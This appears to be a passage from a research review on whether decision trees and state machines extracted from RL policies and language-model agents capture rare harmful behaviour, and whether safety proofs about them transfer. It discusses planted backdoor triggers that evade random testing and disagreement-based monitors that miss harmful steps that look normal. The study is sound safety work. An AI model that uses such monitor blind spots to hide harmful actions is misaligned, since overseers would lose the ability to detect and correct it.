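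Language models are another source of rare events, because they sample words at random and can produce a harmful answer to an ordinary request. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work into defining the event, estimating its probability and exploring what such events have in common. The field is young, but researchers can borrow methods from physics and engineering.

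*SCARCE* (2026) gives an idea of how many fewer samples could be needed. Estimating a probability of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes roughly 10 million plain samples. *Subset simulation* takes about 100,000, because it splits the rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the delivery robot comes within two metres of a person on one trip in ten, within one metre on a tenth of those trips, and so on through five stages that end in a collision. The collision rate is then 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, although no stage is rarer than one in ten. With 20,000 samples per stage, the total is 100,000.

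This requires a measure of how close a run has come to the event. Distance works for a collision, but there is no obvious equivalent for a message that breaks a safety rule. SCARCE therefore learns a measure from the internal states of Llama Guard 3, a language model that screens messages for safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) adapts a related technique from particle simulation and cautions that finding one failure is different from knowing how likely failures are.

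Importance sampling can also give false reassurance if the test seldom produces some of the failures that matter in normal use, a problem *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls under-coverage. Suppose half of the delivery robot's failures happen in low sun and half on wet floors, but the tester almost always simulates low sun. A thousand test runs will probably include no wet-floor failures, and the estimate will be half the true rate. If a wet-floor failure does occur, its weight will be so large that the estimate will be far too high.

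These methods estimate the probability of a predefined event. None of them builds a state machine, but they could help a reviewer check one. For example, if a machine has no path to "deletes a customer's account", an estimate of how often the agent does this would show how much the machine leaves out.

### Using disagreement as an alarm

An abstraction that lacks a rare behaviour may be useful for detecting it. A monitor can run the abstraction alongside the original policy and raise an alarm whenever the policy does something that the abstraction does not allow or assigns a very low probability. Deleting transitions that occurred only once makes a state machine a less complete description, but it makes the alarm more sensitive, because any repeat of a deleted transition now triggers it.

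*Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) extracts a probabilistic state machine from a recurrent network that classifies texts. It then calculates how likely the machine is to reach the network's label, compared with the other labels. The paper reports that this comparison is effective at detecting texts crafted to fool the network.

The evidence for language-model agents is mixed. When *Automata from Agent Traces* replaced 10% of the steps in recorded runs with random steps from the same vocabulary, replay fitness fell to between 0.63 and 0.82, separating altered runs from normal ones with an AUROC of at least 0.917. But replay fitness predicts real failures no better than guessing. Most of these failures evidently consist of familiar steps in a familiar order, and the paper acknowledges that a run made of normal pairs of neighbouring steps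 will still replay. For instance, the airline agent's machine would not flag an unconfirmed cancellation.

An alarm also needs a very accurate abstraction. Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagree with the drones' networks on 2.1% of steps, and their episodes average 100 steps. If the disagreements were independent, 88% of episodes would contain at least one and trigger the alarm. If one episode in 100,000 were harmful, a reviewer would have to find it among 88,000 alarms.

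An alarm that goes off when a robot's network and its tree disagree will miss any blind spot they share. If both overlook wheelchairs, for example, they never disagree about them, so the alarm doesn't go off. An alarm is also too late if it goes off after the robot has hit someone, whereas an agent's harness could hold back an unexpected tool call until a person has checked it.

### Planted triggers

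*PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a policy with a planted trigger as two policies in one. The combined policy behaves like a well-trained agent until the trigger appears, then follows a second policy designed to make the agent fail. The trigger may be a pattern that replaces part of the observation, like the sticker on the parcel, or a particular action by another agent that leads to a state that sets off the second policy.

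A trigger can be almost impossible to find by chance. If another agent has five possible moves at each step, a trigger made of ten of its moves is one of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. A tester trying random sequences would need about 29 million attempts for a 95% chance of hitting it, while an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one. The 3/N limit holds for the conditions in which the recordings were made, but not when someone deliberately chooses the conditions. SCARCE accounts for this in language models by making the share of hostile users an input to its estimate.

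An abstraction built from ordinary recordings can have perfect fidelity to such a policy and contain no sign of the trigger. Most of the remedies don't help, as the last column shows:

| Remedy | Harm by chance | Harm in a rare situation | Harm after a planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording more runs | Yes, with about 3 ÷ rate runs | Yes, with about 3 ÷ rate runs | No, unless the trigger appears |
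| VIPER's weights | No, because each label is the network's chosen action | Yes, if the data include the situation and the network expects a loss | No, unless the data include the trigger |
| Searching starting conditions | Little, because the conditions are ordinary | Yes, if weaker agents fail in similar ways | Only if the search can produce the trigger |
| Estimating rare outputs | Yes, for an event someone has defined | Only if the inputs include the situation | Only if the inputs include the trigger |
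| Alarm on disagreement | Yes, as it happens | Yes, unless the abstraction has the same blind spot | Yes, unless the harmful steps look normal |

Reading the network's action probabilities, if they are available, can also reveal harmful actions that the policy takes only by chance. The 0.001% chance of "reverse" is visible the first time anyone checks the probabilities in the corridor. An abstraction that stores only the most likely action discards this information.

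Uesato and colleagues search only conditions from the agent's training distribution, so their search would not try a sticker that their simulator never generates. Querying the network on arbitrary inputs is less restricted. Weiss and colleagues' queries uncovered mistakes that random sampling had missed, though the networks they tested read short strings of symbols rather than camera images.

*Text Backdoor Detection Using an Interpretable RNN Abstract Model* presents InterRNN, a method that builds a finite state machine from a recurrent text classifier and uses it to look for planted triggers. Because the machine is built from the network's internal computation, it might retain traces of a trigger that don't show in the network's ordinary behaviour. But the method may not work on policies, because an agent's actions affect what it observes next, while a text classifier just gives one label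 per text.

### Has anyone tested this directly?

No published experiment seems to test whether a rare behaviour planted in a policy still appears in a tree, state machine or graph extracted from it. Several studies have planted faults for other purposes.

*ASQ-IT* (2023) and its successor, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), combined two driving policies into one agent. In the later study, the agent drives normally until certain predicates are true, then switches to a policy that drives out of control. Some participants looked for the fault by querying the agent's behaviour. Others used the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which offered 40 video clips ranked by importance. The earlier study had only 13 participants, eight with the query system and five with HIGHLIGHTS. Neither system gives people a readable model of the policy, and a query can find a clip of the switch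 only if the recordings contain one.

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) used a subtler fault. The flawed game-playing agent had almost the same average score as the normal one, and people could not identify it by watching. A suitable flaw was hard to find because many of the agents that were blind to part of the game were too easy to spot. Participants then relied mainly on counterfactual explanations, which are generated images of situations where the agent would act differently. This study is a useful model for testing abstractions because the similar scores rule out the clue that exposed the Breakout machine.

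*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) proposes judging methods by how much they help fix bugs, which is more practical than asking people for ratings. A method could help fix common bugs and still miss a rare one, so the evaluation would need to include bugs that occur at different frequencies.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could train policies to misbehave in one run in 100, one in 10,000 or one in a million, with separate versions that misbehave at random, in unusual situations or in response to a planted trigger. They could then extract each kind of abstraction from the same recordings and note how rare the behaviour has to be before it disappears, and at which stage it does.

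## Does a safety proof about the abstraction hold for the network?

A proof covers every situation in a model, including rare ones that nobody has tested, so proofs are attractive for finding behaviour that recordings miss. But a proof about a decision tree applies to the original network only if someone has also established how closely the tree and the network are related.

### How a checker works

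A checker needs a policy, a model of the environment and a property, all in a form it can compute with. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) gives a small example in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can receive treatment A or treatment B. With A, the patient has a 30% chance of surviving and otherwise needs a second treatment. With B, the patient has a 60% chance of dying and otherwise needs the same second treatment. The second treatment succeeds 80% of the time.

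A policy fixes the choice between A and B, which turns the model into a Markov chain. *Model checking* is automatically computing whether a finite model like this one satisfies a stated property, such as "the probability of death is at most 10%". The checker works backwards from the outcomes. After treatment A, the probability of survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%, so the probability of death is 14% and the property fails. After treatment B, the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%.

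Many safety properties have a time limit. The probability F_k(s) of reaching a failure within k steps from state s follows from the probabilities for k − 1 steps:

F_k(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × F_{k−1}(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′

If s is already a failure, F_k(s) is 1. If it is not and no steps remain, the value is 0.

### The ball at the edge of the screen

This calculation requires a finite list of states. Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on a toy version of Pong in which the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position can take any value within a range, so they could not list the states and used logical formulas instead. Both the tree and the ball's motion divide the states into regions, and within each region the next state is a linear function of the current one. One step of the game can therefore be written as a set of statements of the form "if the state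 is in region i, the next state is given by formula i".

The paddle is at the bottom of the screen, and the ball bounces off the other three sides. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, enough for the slowest ball to cross the screen and come back. If this holds, the player never loses. They gave the negation of this property to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula. If Z3 shows that no such values exist, the property is proved. Any values it finds describe a game in which the property fails.

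The extracted tree had 31 nodes and a perfect score in simulation, but Z3 found a losing game. If the ball starts close to one side, the paddle moves back and forth and can fail to reach it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

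The original network did not have this fault, so extraction had introduced it. Bastani and colleagues add that they cannot know whether the network has other faults. A counterexample from the tree can be tested on the network in a single run. A proof that the repaired tree never loses does not show that the network never loses, because the network may choose a different action in some state where the tree is safe.

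They checked the tree because checking networks is slow. For the Atari version of Pong, they measured how far a state can change before the policy's action changes. This took just under three seconds per state for a 769-node tree. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took 12 to 649 seconds for each of four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

Even a proof about the tree is only as reliable as the environment model it uses. Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong moves from one state to the next, so they could not prove that their tree never loses the game. Z3 proved that a tree keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart, but the proof covers only ten steps of a 200-step run and uses a simplified, linear version of the physics.

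### Five drones and eighteen properties

Farooq and Iqbal checked whether properties of their trees also hold for the networks. Their trees for teams of five drones had about 1,800 internal nodes each. The trees' fidelity was 97.9%, which depended on hand-made features. A program translated the trees into PRISM. Every test in the trees had to use whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12".

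Each leaf of the tree gives one action, but the PRISM model allows for others. If 94% of held-out examples in a leaf have the leaf's action, the modelled drone takes that action with probability 94% and otherwise picks another at random. Five drones have too many joint states to check, so Farooq and Iqbal checked them in pairs. The probability of any collision is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for the ten pairs. Each pair's model represents the other three drones with statistical patterns from 1,000 recorded runs. The whole check took 52 minutes.

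The trees met 16 of the 18 properties, including all five concerned with safety. Farooq and Iqbal then simulated the original networks for 10,000 runs to see whether the results carried over:

| Property | Required | Trees, model checking | Networks, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep a minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
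| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| The team captures all targets in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on all six properties. Farooq and Iqbal conclude that the safety results transfer, with differences of at most 0.6 percentage points. This is reasonable for the conditions they simulated, but the evidence about the networks comes entirely from the simulation. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 runs is about 20 collisions, which is enough to estimate the networks' rate at roughly 0.1% to 0.3% without using the trees.

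The 0.3% is also not a strict upper limit for the trees, because the model of the other drones is an estimate. Farooq and Iqbal say they do not claim a provably conservative bound. For teams of seven, which have 21 pairs, they allow an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair and calculate a worst case of 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points. They state that the total stays well below the 1% limit, but the 1.68 points alone would exceed it. This worst case is probably too high, because 0.08 points was the change in the whole team's total when they halved the calibration data. For seven drones, the check gave 0.41% and simulation gave 0.38%, so the actual error seems small.

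### Why 97.9% fidelity guarantees so little

Farooq and Iqbal also give a mathematical bound that connects a tree to its network. If both start in the same state and face the same chance events, such as gusts of wind, they follow the same path until they first choose different actions. Any run in which the network crashes and the tree doesn't must therefore include at least one step where they choose different actions.

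Let ε be the average share of steps on which they disagree, and let H be the number of steps in a run. The probability of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each step, which is H × ε. It follows that

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + H × ε

With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term of the bound is 4.2. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. It should be even looser for a team, because any of the five drones can disagree with its tree on any step. Counting all five raises the last term to 5 × 4.2 = 21.

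Fidelity would have to be far higher for the bound to be useful. To show that a single agent fails in at most 1% of runs when its tree fails in 0.3%, H × ε must be at most 0.007, which means the tree can disagree with the network on at most one step in about 28,600. Farooq and Iqbal's trees disagree on one step in 48, and their trees with more than twice as many nodes still disagree on one in 59.

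The bound is so pessimistic because it treats every disagreement as a crash, but in practice it matters where the disagreements occur. In Farooq and Iqbal's tests, 68% of disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range, and only 7% where another drone was within two cells. Farooq and Iqbal use this to explain why the collision figures matched so well.

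The 7% offers limited reassurance, because drones may seldom come that close to each other. If the drones spent 2% of their steps within two cells of another drone, the trees would disagree with the networks on about 7% of those steps, more than three times the average rate. Farooq and Iqbal do not report how much time the drones spend that close together. A disagreement elsewhere can also put a drone on a path to a later collision.

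All these results assume that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid. Farooq and Iqbal warn that they do not cover drones that start in a cluster, near the boundary or in positions chosen by an adversary. They point out that one can rerun the model checker with other starting positions without building new trees. That would give new results for the trees, but one would also have to measure fidelity again and rerun the simulations of the networks.

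### Abstractions that include every possible behaviour

A *sound* abstraction allows everything the network could do, and usually more. If failure is unlikely in the abstraction, it is at least as unlikely for the network. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such abstractions for networks that choose actions with some randomness.

For each abstract state, Bacci and Parker compute limits on the probability that the network gives to each action anywhere in that set of states. They get these limits by solving optimisation problems over the network's weights rather than by averaging recordings, so a rare state counts as much as a common one. They also include every state that could follow each action. This produces an *interval Markov decision process*, in which each transition has a range of probabilities. The model checker uses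 the worst value in every range, and Bacci and Parker prove that the result is an upper bound on the network's probability of failure within k steps.

When the delivery robot's vocabulary lacked a predicate for people, its policy graph gave "stop" a probability of 3%, which looked like noise. A sound abstraction would give it a range from 0% to 100%, showing readers that the node combines very different states. Bacci and Parker's method keeps splitting such nodes until no range is wider than a chosen limit.

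The worst-case bound can be loose. Suppose the robot's probability of driving on towards a person is between 0.1% and 2%, depending on the lighting, and that it meets three people. The checker has to use 2% each time, which gives a collision probability of about 5.9%. If the lighting is nearly always good, the true figure is close to 0.3%.

Bacci and Parker's results vary in the same way. For a car following another car, they calculated upper bounds on the probability of a crash within seven steps that ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape of the abstract states and how finely they were split. All the bounds are valid, so the true probability is at most 3.1%, but a reader who had only the coarsest abstraction might think the policy was dangerous. The tightest bound took 152 minutes to compute, and the loosest took 29.

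The method is also limited to short runs and small networks. With a three-hour time limit, Bacci and Parker typically reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for the car and six for a pendulum. Their networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each, and they had exact equations for every environment. Within those limits, a sound abstraction includes rare behaviour. It would even include behaviour caused by a planted trigger, as long as the environment model includes states where the trigger appears.

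### Learning the model and measuring its error

Often nobody has equations for the environment, so Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez learn a model from runs in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021). An autoencoder compresses each state into a short binary code. Training also produces a model of the transitions between codes and a distilled policy that chooses actions from the codes alone. Model checkers can handle this smaller system.

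To measure the model's error, they run the distilled policy in the real environment. At each step, they look up the probability p that the model gave to the code that actually came next. The loss L is the average of 1 − p. The number of steps needed to estimate L to within e, with a probability δ of being wrong, is

steps ≥ ln(4/δ) ÷ (2e²)

For e = 0.01 and δ = 0.5%, this is about 33,400 steps, however large the environment is. The loss then limits the average difference between the model and reality:

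average difference in failure probability ≤ γL ÷ (1 − γ)

The probabilities are discounted by γ at each step, so later failures count less. With γ = 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 200 counts as a failure probability of only 13%.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023), a follow-up with a better training method, reports losses between 0.13 and 0.65 on five control tasks with γ = 0.99. The bound is 99 times the loss, so it ranges from 13 to 64 across the tasks. These bounds are as uninformative as the 4.2 for the drones, even though the distilled policies performed about as well as the original networks.

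Part of the problem is how Delgrange and colleagues estimate the loss L. If two codes are equally likely to come next and the model correctly gives each a probability of 50%, L is still 0.5. They acknowledge that their estimate can overstate the true loss for this reason. A bound of one percentage point would require an L of about 0.0001, which is possible only if the next code is almost always predictable.

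The guarantees are even weaker for rare states. Delgrange and colleagues also bound the difference in value between two states with the same code, but this bound grows as the policy visits the states less often. If it visits each of them on one step in 10,000, the bound is 20,000 times as large. Both papers also state that the guarantees hold only for the distilled policy. The approach is therefore better suited to replacing the network than to finding out whether the network is safe.

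### Querying the network in every reachable state

If the environment has a manageable number of states, the policy can be checked without an abstraction. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that starts in the initial state, queries the network for its action, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is the exact Markov chain that the network produces in the modelled environment, and Storm, an existing model checker, then calculates the probabilities. The chain needs no fidelity check against the network because every action in it comes from the network.

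This also leaves less to check, because the tool ignores states the network never reaches. In a taxi task, the full model has 8,576 states and the network's chain has 252. In a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full model but could check the network's chain, which took about 55 minutes in total.

The number of states grows quickly, though. The chain for the obstacle task has 10⁶ states on a 10 × 10 grid, 11⁶ on an 11 × 11 grid and 12⁶, or about 3 million, on a 12 × 12 grid. The last was too large for Gross and colleagues' laptop, which had 8 GB of memory. A bigger computer would help, but at this rate doubling the sides of the grid multiplies the number of states by 64. Farooq and Iqbal say that tools of this kind cannot handle teams whose members act on their own observations and messages, which is why they used trees.

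The check is also exact only for the modelled environment. Gross applied COOL-MC to sepsis treatment, using a model built from about 17,000 patient records. The model groups similar patients into clusters, and the network receives each cluster's average measurements. The check therefore covers the network's treatment for the average patient in each cluster, and a patient far from that average might receive a different one.

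The trained network achieved the highest survival probability possible in this model. Gross also removed the network's inputs one at a time and found that it relied mainly on earlier doses, not on changes in the patient's condition. He warns that such a rule might fail for patients unlike those in the data. The survival probability was exact, but it did not reveal this risk.

### Costs and current limits

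| Approach | Policy that the result covers | Environment model | Main limitation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an extracted tree (Bastani and colleagues, Farooq and Iqbal) | The tree | Required | No useful bound for the network |
| Sound abstraction (Bacci and Parker) | The network | Required | Loose bounds and runs of 6 to 20 steps |
| Learned model (Delgrange and colleagues) | The distilled policy | Learned from runs | Bounds far above 1 |
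| Querying every state (Gross and colleagues) | The network | Required, with a finite number of states | Ran out of memory at about 3 million states |

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) finds that the most mature tools check one decision at a time. Such a tool can prove, for example, that small sensor errors never make a robot drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. It needs no model of the environment, but it cannot prove that a whole run is safe, because a series of individually acceptable actions may still end in a collision. Methods that check whole runs do not yet have standard benchmarks.

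The survey also describes a trade-off between certainty and speed in finding all the states in which a network chooses an unsafe action. On one benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A method based on sampling found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. That may be enough for debugging, but a safety guarantee would also have to account for the remaining 9.5%.

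Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long runs as an open problem, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them. Networks with memory are hard to verify because their actions depend on which memory states can occur, and standard methods include impossible states, which causes false alarms. Transformers, including language models, are also hard to verify because their attention mechanism does not divide into linear regions as the toy Pong formulas do, and because their input is a history of varying length.

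For language-model agents, the main remaining option is to check state machines built from logs, but these checks can raise false alarms and miss real violations. In the earlier airline example, a model checker would report that the agent can cancel a booking without asking for confirmation, although the agent never does. If the extraction procedure had deleted the only recorded transition to "delete the customer's account", the checker would prove that no account is ever deleted.
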